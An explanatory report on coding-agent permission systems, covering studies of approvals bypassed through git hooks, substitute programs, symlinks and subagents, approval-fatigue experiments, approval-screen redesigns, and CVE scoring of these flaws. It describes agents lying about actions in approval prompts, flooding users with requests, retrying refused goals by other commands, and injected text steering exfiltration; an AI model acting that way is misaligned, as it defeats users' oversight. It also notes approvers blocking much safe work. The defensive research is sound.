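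The approved rule, the command's text and the declared tool were all correct, so the command passed Claude Code's check. In one run, the model said it shouldn't use read permission to write and declined to make any change itself, but the substitute program had already made one.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks before running a command that changes PATH, but in the test PATH had been changed before the command ran. Developers make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as activating a Python virtual environment, which puts the project's own folder at the front of PATH. A harness could look up the program and show its full path before asking for approval, but this wouldn't show which other programs that program starts.

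Switching between declared tools gave the opposite result. The settings allowed Claude Code's web tool to fetch pages from one website, and the task asked the agent to reach an unrelated address with the shell command `curl`. Claude Code refused in all 19 runs, which shows that permission for the web tool doesn't carry over to the shell. But Anthropic warns that an agent allowed to run shell commands freely can still reach any address with `curl`, so the result doesn't show that the agent is cut off from the network.

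### Results that follow from documented behavior

Some of the highest rates are for features that Anthropic documents. When a user answers a shell command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code usually saves a rule that, by design, also applies to future sessions in the same repository. Users could still be surprised, because a similar approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends.

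The test of old approvals may not have depended on those approvals, because Anthropic lists `cat` among the commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and normally runs without asking, regardless of what the rules allow. If version 2.1.197 did the same, the agent could have read the file without any saved rule, so the 100% result is weak evidence about old approvals. In Wang's logs of the commit test, Claude Code ran commands such as `git status` that no rule covered, which suggests that such a list was active. If it was, the substitute `cat` could also have run in a project where the user had approved nothing.

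The delegation result concerns subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, and that a lasting approval given to a background subagent applies to the whole session. In Wang's test, the settings allowed the script and the prompt explicitly asked the main agent to have a subagent run it, so it's hard to see what the user would object to. The 95% figure shows that Claude Code doesn't tie a rule to one agent, but it doesn't measure how often unwanted actions occur.

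Claude Code also allowed `git commit -m "wip" && git status` in one run, and Wang infers from this that it tolerates extra text after an approved command. A simpler explanation, based on Anthropic's documentation, is that Claude Code splits such a line and checks each part separately, and `git status` is on the read-only list.

These objections don't apply to the commit or the substitute program, because both had effects beyond anything a reasonable reader would expect from the rule's text.

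### How far the rates apply

All of these rates are conditional on Wang having planted a hook, a substitute program or a test script that reads a particular file. They don't measure how many real projects contain such things, and Wang doesn't claim that they do. The 45% figure therefore doesn't mean that 45% of all agents' commits include unwanted changes.

The runs weren't independent either. They shared one machine with the researcher's own plugins and settings, and in all 138 valid runs Claude Code started with a summary of an earlier session. The intervals in the table were calculated as if the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. This matters most for the commit test, where the outcome depended on the wording the model chose, and less for the substitute program, because the shell picks the first `cat` it finds regardless of what the model has read.

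An error in the automatic scoring also affected the first results. The program counted a run as safe if Claude Code refused any call, even when an earlier call had already read the marked file. A manual check found the error, and correcting it raised the scope rate from 80% to 100%. The check covered five runs per test, and the reviewer could see the program's verdict, so it was useful for finding mistakes but not as independent confirmation.

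The paper is a working draft from September 2026 and covers one product. Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex 0.154.0, but found no approval step for individual calls in its scripted mode, and a hook that Codex had accepted never ran. Wang couldn't open OpenAI's documentation to check whether this was intended, so the study has no comparable figures for Codex.

### A signed token for each approval

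Wang also built a prototype defense called Approval Token. It ties an approval to seven details:

```
token = H_k(principal, agent_id, session_id, tool,
            hash of arguments, scope, expiry)
```

H_k is a keyed hash (HMAC-SHA256), which turns these details into a short code that nobody can calculate without the secret key k. Changing any detail produces a different code. The system works in three steps:

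1. When the user grants an approval, a separate program calculates the token and stores it. The agent doesn't receive the token or the key.
2. Before each shell command or web request, a hook looks for an approved rule that covers it and recalculates the token from the details of the new call.
3. If no stored, unexpired token matches, the hook refuses the call.

For an approved pattern, the arguments field contains the pattern's text because the final command doesn't exist yet. The token therefore adds checks on who is acting, in which session and until when, but it doesn't narrow the range of commands the pattern allows.

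Wang replayed 118 of the recorded runs through the hook. The rate fell from 95% to 0% for delegation and from 100% to 0% for old approvals. It stayed at 100% for scope and 10% for descriptions, and was already 0% for the switch between declared tools. Wang didn't replay the runs with the substitute `cat`, but the token shouldn't help there because none of the seven details changes.

The commit rate fell from 45% to 40%, a difference of one run. In that run, the command had `git status` on the end, and the hook blocked it because the whole line no longer matched the approved text exactly. By luck, this also kept the unstaged change out of the commit.

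In six further live runs, three with a subagent and three with an old approval, the hook blocked every attempt, and none of the agents completed its task. In the old-approval runs, Wang had stored the token under an invented session ID, so any call from the real session would fail, even a legitimate one. It remains untested whether the token can block unwanted reuse while allowing useful reuse.

### Why the token can't see what a hook does

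The hook that checks the token runs before the command starts, so it can check only the request's sender, session, tool and text. Git then starts as a new process and runs the pre-commit hook as a child process. By the time the pre-commit hook stages Ana's notes, the token check is over. A stricter comparison of the command's text wouldn't help, because nothing in the request has changed. Wang confirmed this in a live run, where the token check allowed the approved commit and the commit still included the unstaged change.

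Wang considers two other approaches. In the first, the harness would record the state of the machine when the user approves a command and ask for approval again if something has changed by the time the command runs. This would catch a hook added in between, but in all of Wang's tests the hook or script was there from the start. To catch those, the second approach, which Wang didn't test, would have the harness inspect the project's hooks and scripts before the user approves the command and work out what they will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead gives a model that acts as the approver an "effects report" on the command before it decides.

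An operating-system sandbox also restricts child processes, so it could stop a substitute `cat` from changing files outside the workspace. But it wouldn't protect Ana's notes, because they are inside the workspace and the sandbox has to let Git commit files there.

Another weakness is that the prototype stores the key in a file that the agent's own user account can read, and the hook doesn't check Claude Code's Read tool. An agent that searched for the key could find it and, in principle, calculate valid tokens itself. A real product would have to keep the key under a separate account or in protected hardware.

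### Predicting a command's effects

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the inspection that Wang left untested. It uses nearly the same name for a narrower problem, in which the approval record names the command correctly but omits an effect of the work that the command starts. The paper sorts effects into six types: running a process, working with files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and using MCP tools.

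Their main comparison covers 111 pairs of an approval and a run. For each pair, they checked whether the available information disclosed every type of effect that occurred:

| Information available before the run | Incomplete, of all 111 | Incomplete, of the 11 from real projects |
|---|---|---|
| The fields of the approval itself | 40 | 10 |
| Plus general knowledge of the command | 17 | 2 |
| Plus the project's own scripts and settings | 13 | 0 |

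The first row is less serious than it sounds. In one case, an agent asked for approval to install the libraries for Vite, a tool for building websites. The researchers recorded the approval as permission to run a process, and the installation also wrote files. Any developer would expect that from general knowledge of the command. In the two real-project runs that remain in the second row, an agent called a documentation tool on an MCP server, and the call also used the network. Only the project's configuration showed in advance that it would.

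The Vite and MCP omissions each appeared in two products, so neither is unique to Anthropic's Claude Code. The affected products also include GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code.

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test for a proven case, requiring evidence that the approval process permitted that exact command and that the approval and the observed run belong to the same unchanged context. Of the 40 incomplete approvals, eight had evidence of permission, but none passed the full test. The study shows that approval records omit information, but not that a user was misled in any of these runs.

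The paper's clearest experiment uses two projects in which the agent runs the same command, `npm run build`. In the first, the build script writes a file. In the second, it writes the file and also contacts a network address, which the researchers' policy forbids. The right decisions are to allow the first build and refuse the second, but a rule based only on the command must allow both with the same probability, p. It is therefore right with probability p in the first project and 1 − p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no such rule can be reliably right in both projects.

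The researchers' program distinguished the two projects by reading the build script, and it made the correct decision in both. The researchers then rewrote the network script in five ways, and the program caught three versions but allowed two. An attacker who controls the script can keep rewriting it until the program allows it.

The researchers also tested their predictions on 18 new workflows from public projects, 17 of which ran. Adding the predicted effects to the approval record cut the number of missed effects from 10 to 3. Most prediction checks in Claude Code took less than a tenth of a second.

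But the six types are too coarse for Ana's problem. A commit already changes files, so a hook that adds another file doesn't produce a new type of effect. To warn her, the record would have to list the files the commit will contain, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't distinguish between paths.

The predictions also led the researchers' policy to request another approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In nine of those that ran, the command alone had already shown every type of effect that occurred. In a later replay, a more selective rule requested approval in only seven workflows, but it made no request in two of the seven where the command alone had not shown every type of effect.

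## How well people judge approval prompts, and what better prompts change

An approval dialog protects a user only if it describes the action correctly and the user reads it before answering. GhostApproval showed that the description can be wrong. Several 2026 studies examined whether people read these dialogs, and most suggest that people give them little attention.

### What developers say they do

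In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Most respondents lived in the United States, and half used an agent every day. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had rushed through the questions.

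Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action "without close review". In total, 64% often did this for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who check an agent's code don't necessarily check the actions it takes while working, and a command that reads a password file leaves no trace in the code.

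Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about problems makes developers careless. The researchers suggest that some developers watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request, but their survey can't test this.

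Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, or because people who inspect diffs are more careful in general.

These answers are all self-reports, and the survey had no questions about allowlists, which change which actions a person is asked to approve. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible. So the survey shows that people give many approvals little thought, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

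### A game with 409,000 decisions

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports actual decisions, though from a browser game. Players approved or denied commands from an imaginary coding agent while a timer counted down. The results, published in August, cover about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed one threat in three.

| Type of threat | Missed |
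|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a new scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files the task doesn't need, such as cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players also blocked a lot of harmless work. They refused to delete a folder of build output 45% of the time, although developers routinely delete such folders before a new build. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

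The command that players missed most often in the game was `npm run analyze`, which ran a project script that sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 65% of the time, even though the script's contents appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt. The miss rate across three commands of this kind was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

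The one-in-three figure is weak evidence of how well developers judge prompts in real work. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were being tested, so they were probably more suspicious than a developer at work. But they also had only seconds to decide and didn't know the project. For example, a developer who keeps no passwords in `.zshrc` can safely let an agent read it, but a player couldn't know whether the file contained any. These differences have opposite effects, and the game provides no way to tell which is larger.

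The comparisons between commands are more useful because players saw all of them under the same conditions. They suggest that people recognize an obviously destructive deletion much more reliably than an inconspicuous read of a credentials file, and that a familiar script name makes harmful behavior much harder to notice.

Players also missed more threats towards the end of a session. Fatigue could explain this, but Wauters points out that players may have hurried as time ran out.

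### When the dangerous command is rare

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment closer to normal use. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

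The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

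This result is far worse than the game's. The testers weren't expecting an attack and encountered only one, which is much more like real work. But they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than Ana does.

Anthropic used this study to justify making auto mode the default, but its article doesn't give the number of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the study. In earlier figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by the company's own employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes in that article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the study suggests that few people do.

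Anthropic's usage figures are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex. Some surely do, but even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all prompts because most commands are safe, and would reject plans more often because a plan contains many more things to disagree with.

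### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the original source of the data on how approval varies with experience. It covers Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

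Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people stop checking each action in advance and start watching for trouble, which fits what Wu and colleagues suggest about their own respondents.

Interrupting works when an agent has misunderstood the task, but it works less well for security, because an agent can read a key and send it out in a moment, and stopping it afterwards doesn't undo the leak. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Those who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier, so the figures don't prove that experience changes users' behavior. They were also collected before auto mode became the default.

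Many people had already weakened the approval dialogs through their settings. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered a language such as Python, which can do anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

Something similar happens in code review, though reviewing finished code isn't the same as answering a prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 400 people's 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points, while approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

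### Prompts that nobody reads and prompts that mislead

Users may give a bad approval because they don't read an accurate dialog, or because the dialog they read is wrong or incomplete. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 reports about coding agents misusing files, the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, people had turned on automatic approval, often because they were getting too many prompts. In 31, the prompts didn't explain what the command would do to the files, and a few reports involved both problems.

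If people don't read accurate prompts, the remedy is to ask less often. A sandbox can make many questions unnecessary, and a classifier can handle the routine ones, so that the few remaining dialogs stand out. Adding text to a dialog that nobody reads won't help and could make things worse.

If an approval prompt gives wrong information, its contents have to change. The developers in the GhostApproval tests could not have learned where the link led, however carefully they read the dialog. Asking less often doesn't fix this, because the remaining dialogs would still show the wrong file.

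The `npm run analyze` prompt falls between the two. The information was on the screen, but players had to find it in the agent's history and connect it to the command themselves. Moving the script's contents into the dialog might have helped, though Wauters didn't test this.

Having users write rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts, but it may let through more unwanted actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

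Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that people may repeatedly approve the same thing because they are tired of being asked, so a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They recommend separating "no to this action" from "no to this whole approach". Otherwise, an agent that is told "no" may try to get the same result with a different command.

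Four redesigns change what the approver sees. Only one of them has a published test with people.

### Showing where a write will land

The simplest change is to print the canonical path and mark it clearly if it lies outside the workspace. For Ana's forgotten link, the dialog could read:

```
Edit:       notes.txt
Writes to:  /home/ana/garden/todo.txt
            OUTSIDE THE WORKSPACE
```

The prompt should also show the second line for shell copies and moves whenever the harness can determine the destination, because the SymJack attack used a copy. A file inside the workspace that starts other programs needs its own warning, because the words "inside the workspace" would reassure users.

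There seems to be no published trial of this display on its own, with people or with models, so nobody knows how many bad writes it would prevent or how many good ones users would refuse because the warning alarmed them. The logical case for it is strong, because a user can't object to a destination that the dialog doesn't show.

The harness also has to write to the file it displayed, even if a program swaps a folder for a link while Ana is reading.

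### Drawing the dialog from the pending action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, deal with that swap as part of a larger design. Their prototype, ASU, puts a separate program called a gateway between the agent and everything it can change. The agent can't alter the gateway, which handles each request as follows:

1. It turns the tool call into a standard description, Δ, which lists the tool, the type of effect, every argument and every recipient or file. It makes paths absolute, and it resolves symbolic links if it runs on the machine where the action will take place.
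2. It calculates a short fingerprint of the description, h = SHA-256(Δ). Any change to the call gives a different fingerprint.
3. It draws an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box, marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains h.
5. The gateway carries out its stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

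Wang's signed approval token also ties an approval to the details of a call, but it doesn't change the dialog's wording. ASU's card follows rules aimed at the tricks Checkmarx described. It replaces invisible characters with visible markers, shortens long blank stretches and flags any command that contains inline code.

In the main test, 15 language models acted as approvers, and each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, first from the agent's description alone and then from the card. They refused 30% of the attacks with only the description and 98% with the card. In one attack, the agent tried to send a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused the card, which listed both recipients.

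The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of a real message, and the models refused to send a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

The increase from 30% to 98% would probably be smaller for a coding agent, because the baseline prompt contained only the agent's own account of what it was doing, while Claude Code's dialog also shows the actual command. ASU's card describes only the call, not what a Git hook or a project script does afterwards, so it would not have saved Ana's notes.

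The researchers simulated the human approvers, using error rates they chose themselves, and did not test real people. They replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack in which the agent lied about what it was doing. When the agent wrote the prompt, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the card, 3% succeeded if the simulated approver compared it with the task, but 54% still succeeded if the approver believed the agent's explanation in the untrusted box. Removing the box lowered that 54% to 5%. Designers who want people to read the facts should perhaps leave out the agent's explanation, or at least keep it collapsed.

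Tying the approval to the exact call worked more reliably. When an approval was tied only to a session, an attacker could swap a link after the user had agreed. This attack succeeded in every simulated trial, but never against ASU. In these tests, moving the approval to a phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy dialog on the computer.

However, the card can't fix approval fatigue. When the simulated agent kept sending requests to wear the approver down, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though ASU limits the number of requests. None of the seven common agent-building toolkits that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this limited the number of approval requests within a run. They did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

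### Running the command before deciding

A shell command's text may never reveal what a script will do, but running the script does. *Shall We Approve?* describes a program named Caper that runs each command provisionally and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network turned off and records the requests that the command's processes make to the operating system. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
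3. It boils this record down to a short report of lasting file changes, attempts to connect to the network and reads of credential files. For small text files, the report includes a diff.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and passes on the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

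The most informative test used 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so reading the request and command wasn't enough to tell them apart.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Model that reads only the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
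| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report, the model prevented much of the harm, but only by also blocking most of the safe work. Predicting the effects from the project's files, as Zhang and colleagues do, prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked as many safe commands as it did without a report. It kept blocking them because a prediction might be wrong, and approved them more readily when it could see what had happened.

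The researchers also replaced Claude Code's auto mode classifier with Caper, and harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the same dangerous tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge in both cases, so the difference came from the information available to the judge. Because the researchers tested auto mode with Luna, its result doesn't show how well it works with Anthropic's own model.

On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, Caper cut harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without an approver, because it declined or stopped to ask more often. A typical decision took about three seconds, which is quick enough for most commands but would add up over a long session.

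It matters that the decision comes before the changes take effect. YoloFS, an earlier system from Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. Under YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, often because the agent saw the damage and did not undo it.

Caper would probably have caught Wang's substitute `cat`, since the change to the configuration file would appear in the report. Ana's commit is harder to catch because Git stores commits in compressed form, so a list of changed files on disk might not include her notes. The harness could run the commit provisionally and then use Git to list the files it contains.

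A provisional run has limits that a better report can't remove. Caper can undo changes only inside the container, so the network has to stay off until the decision, and a command that needs to download something may fail. A hostile script could detect the trial run and either do nothing harmful or delay the damage. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this. Caper also checks only shell commands, so a harmful edit through a file tool would need a different safeguard.

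A person could read the same report, and developers are used to checking diffs. Nobody has tested whether people would judge the report as well as the model did.

### Showing what a series of actions adds up to

Steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user approves because the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

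Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that shows the user's original instruction word for word and the exact pending action. Above the buttons, one sentence explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that sentence is based on.

To produce the sentence, a monitor outside the agent's control keeps track of where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor records at least all of their origins for the new file:

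```
L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)
```

This is deliberately cautious. It keeps the monitor from omitting a sensitive source, even though the new file may contain nothing from one of the inputs. If its record is incomplete, the monitor, like a good path check, reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested this redesign on 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

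| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the original instruction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts organized around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

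Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The ledger did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With only 20 people per screen, the ledger's extra benefit is plausible but unproven.

The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description. That is fine for a few important decisions, but over the dozens of prompts in a long coding session, the extra time could bring back the fatigue that leads people to stop reading. The study couldn't show this because each person made only 12 decisions and knew to expect trouble in some of them.

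For coding agents, the ledger would be most useful with project scripts. An agent may edit a build script early in a session and ask to run `npm run build` an hour later, when Ana has forgotten the edit or never saw it. A sentence such as "this command runs a script that the agent changed today" would link the command to the edit. But build scripts that call other scripts create a chain of several steps, and the ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on such chains. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those violations with either.

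The researchers also let the monitor block actions with no person involved. In 120 runs with an attack, one agent carried out the harmful action 52 times without the monitor and 6 times with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

Those results depended on the monitor detecting every event. When it missed some events and blocked every "unknown", the share of harmless runs that were completed dropped to 76.7%. A coding harness often records only that it started a command, and would need something like Caper's recording to identify which files the command's processes read and wrote.

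## How the weaknesses are classified, scored and disputed

A vendor usually fixes a misleading prompt only if it accepts that the prompt is a flaw and not the user's mistake. Flaws that vendors accept normally get a public record with a weakness type and a severity score. Choosing the type and score takes more judgment than it appears to. Some of the best-known cases have no record because the vendor rejected the report.

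### Five types of weakness

The US nonprofit MITRE maintains CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. Version 5.0 lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Five entries cover most of the file and dialog flaws in coding agents.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | A path built from outside input leads out of the permitted folder | The Git MCP server staged a file whose path contained ".." parts (CVE-2026-27735) |
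| CWE-59, link following | A program opens a name that turns out to be a link to the wrong file | Cursor wrote through a link it had failed to resolve (CVE-2026-50549) |
| CWE-61, Unix symbolic link following | The same, for symbolic links on Unix systems | Claude Code read a denied file through a link (CVE-2026-25724) |
| CWE-367, time of check to time of use | Something changes between the check and the use | A helper program swapped a folder for a link just before Claude Code wrote a file |
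| CWE-451, misrepresentation of critical information | The interface shows the user something wrong or hides something important | Claude Code's dialog named `project_settings.json`, a link to another file |

The official records assign CWE-59 and CWE-61 to these flaws, and Wiz assigned CWE-451. The other two matches follow from MITRE's definitions. Three of the five entries belong to one family:

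```
CWE-706   a name leads to the wrong thing
  CWE-22    path traversal
  CWE-59    link following
    CWE-61    Unix symbolic links
    CWE-62    Unix hard links
    CWE-1386  Windows junctions
```

Path traversal and link following need separate fixes. For example, MITRE's *CWE-22* corrects a flawed Python program by removing the ".." parts from a path and checking that the result starts with the permitted folder. This stops path traversal, but it checks only the path's text, so a symbolic link inside the folder would still lead to a file outside.

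MITRE's *CWE-59* seems a better choice than *CWE-61* for most symbolic link flaws in coding agents, because it does not require a combination of weaknesses. *CWE-61* requires four together: predictable names, a race between processes, a name that leads to the wrong object, and incorrect permissions. That definition fits coding agents badly because a link in a cloned repository is there from the start, so the attack needs no race, and all the permissions can be correct.

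Vulnerability records classify similar flaws differently. Claude Code has twice let a link bypass a deny rule. OSV's *Claude Code* (2025) lists the first flaw, CVE-2025-59829, under CWE-61 alone. The record for the second, CVE-2026-25724, adds CWE-285 (improper authorization), although the two descriptions are almost the same. A search for CWE-61 alone will find both but miss Cursor's flaw, which is listed under CWE-59.

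MITRE's *CWE-367* notes that not every symbolic link problem is a race. A narrower entry, CWE-363, covers races that lead to link following, such as the one in Claude Code. MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before use, because the check creates a false sense of security. Shortening the gap between check and use, as Claude Code's second check did, makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

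### The weakness missing from Cursor's record

Wiz describes GhostApproval as two weaknesses, link following (CWE-61) and a misleading dialog (CWE-451). The official record for Cursor's flaw lists only CWE-59 and doesn't mention the misleading diff that Wiz found. Cursor's record could have included both weaknesses, since a record can list several, as the one for CVE-2026-25724 does.

Because of this omission, anyone who counts CWE-451 records to find out how often dialogs mislead people would miss Cursor's dialog. They would also miss Claude Code's, which Wiz considers the clearest example, because Anthropic rejected the report and the finding has no CVE number. A developer who works only from the record might fix the link handling and never look at the dialog.

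However, MITRE allows CWE-451 to be used only after review, because it is a broad class and a more specific entry may fit better. MITRE also notes that many misrepresentation problems result from some other weakness. In Cursor's case, resolving the path properly would have prevented the bad write and given the dialog a correct path to show.

But a review finds no better entry. The two more specific entries under CWE-451 cover characters that look alike and windows or frames layered over each other, not a dialog that shows a link's name instead of its destination. MITRE's examples for CWE-451 include one very close to GhostApproval, in which a program removed control characters from a file name before displaying it in a permission dialog, so the user could approve access to the wrong file. Checkmarx's padded commands also fit, since MITRE counts text pushed out of view as a form of misrepresentation.

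Augment wrote to the file without asking, so CWE-451 doesn't fit its case. A related entry, CWE-356, seems closer because it covers unsafe actions taken without user interaction.

### Comparing 2.3 with 9.8

Published severity scores for these link flaws range from 2.3 for Claude Code's CVE-2026-25724 to 9.8 for Cursor's CVE-2026-50549, but these two scores use different versions of CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) lists the Claude Code flaw at 2.3 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) lists the Cursor flaw at 9.3 under version 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3. The two flaws are therefore 7.0 points apart under version 4.0 and 2.3 points apart under version 3.

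The scores also come from different organizations. NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) and *CVE-2026-50549* list GitHub as the source of the version 4.0 scores. The advisories are on the vendors' GitHub pages, so Anthropic and Cursor presumably chose the ratings. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25724* and Akaoma's *CVE-2026-50549 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) attribute the version 3.1 scores to NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD.

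| Rating | Claude Code, 4.0 | Cursor, 4.0 | Claude Code, 3.1 | Cursor, 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack needs special preconditions | Yes | No | No separate rating | No separate rating |
| User interaction | Passive | None | None | None |
| Harm to confidentiality (secrecy) | Low | High | High | High |
| Harm to integrity (unwanted changes) | Low | High | None | High |
| Harm to availability (loss of service) | Low | High | None | High |
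| Score | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

Version 3.1 calculates one number for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and another for its impact, then adds them and rounds up to one decimal place. Both flaws have the same exploitability ratings. A "high" harm has a weight of 0.56, which gives:

```
exploitability, both flaws = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
impact, Claude Code        = 6.42 × 0.56                      = 3.60
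impact, Cursor             = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³)               = 5.87

Claude Code: 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5
Cursor:      3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
```

This gap in scores comes entirely from impact. Claude Code's flaw let the agent read a forbidden file, while Cursor's let it write files and run code. NIST rated user interaction "none" for both flaws. If it had decided that the Claude Code attack required user interaction, the flaw would have scored 6.5.

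Version 4.0 doesn't add two numbers in this way. It sorts combinations of ratings into groups, each with a score from a fixed table. Changing Cursor's ratings into Claude Code's a step at a time shows where the seven points go:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Cursor's ratings | 9.3 |
| Lower all three harms from high to low | 6.9 |
| Change user interaction from none to passive | 5.3 |
| Add special preconditions | 2.3 |

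User interaction accounts for 1.6 points here and the preconditions for 3.0, though the split depends on the order in which the two ratings are applied. Their effect also depends on how much harm the flaw can do. Claude Code's other link flaw, CVE-2026-39861, still scored 7.7 despite preconditions and passive interaction, presumably because it could let an attacker run code.

Some of the ratings are hard to defend. Cursor's record lists user interaction as "none", but its description includes the user entering a harmless prompt. Terra's attack on Claude Code also starts with a routine request, but user interaction is rated "passive" there, which seems right for both. The "low" confidentiality rating in Claude Code's record seems too lenient, because people tend to write deny rules for the files they most want to keep secret.

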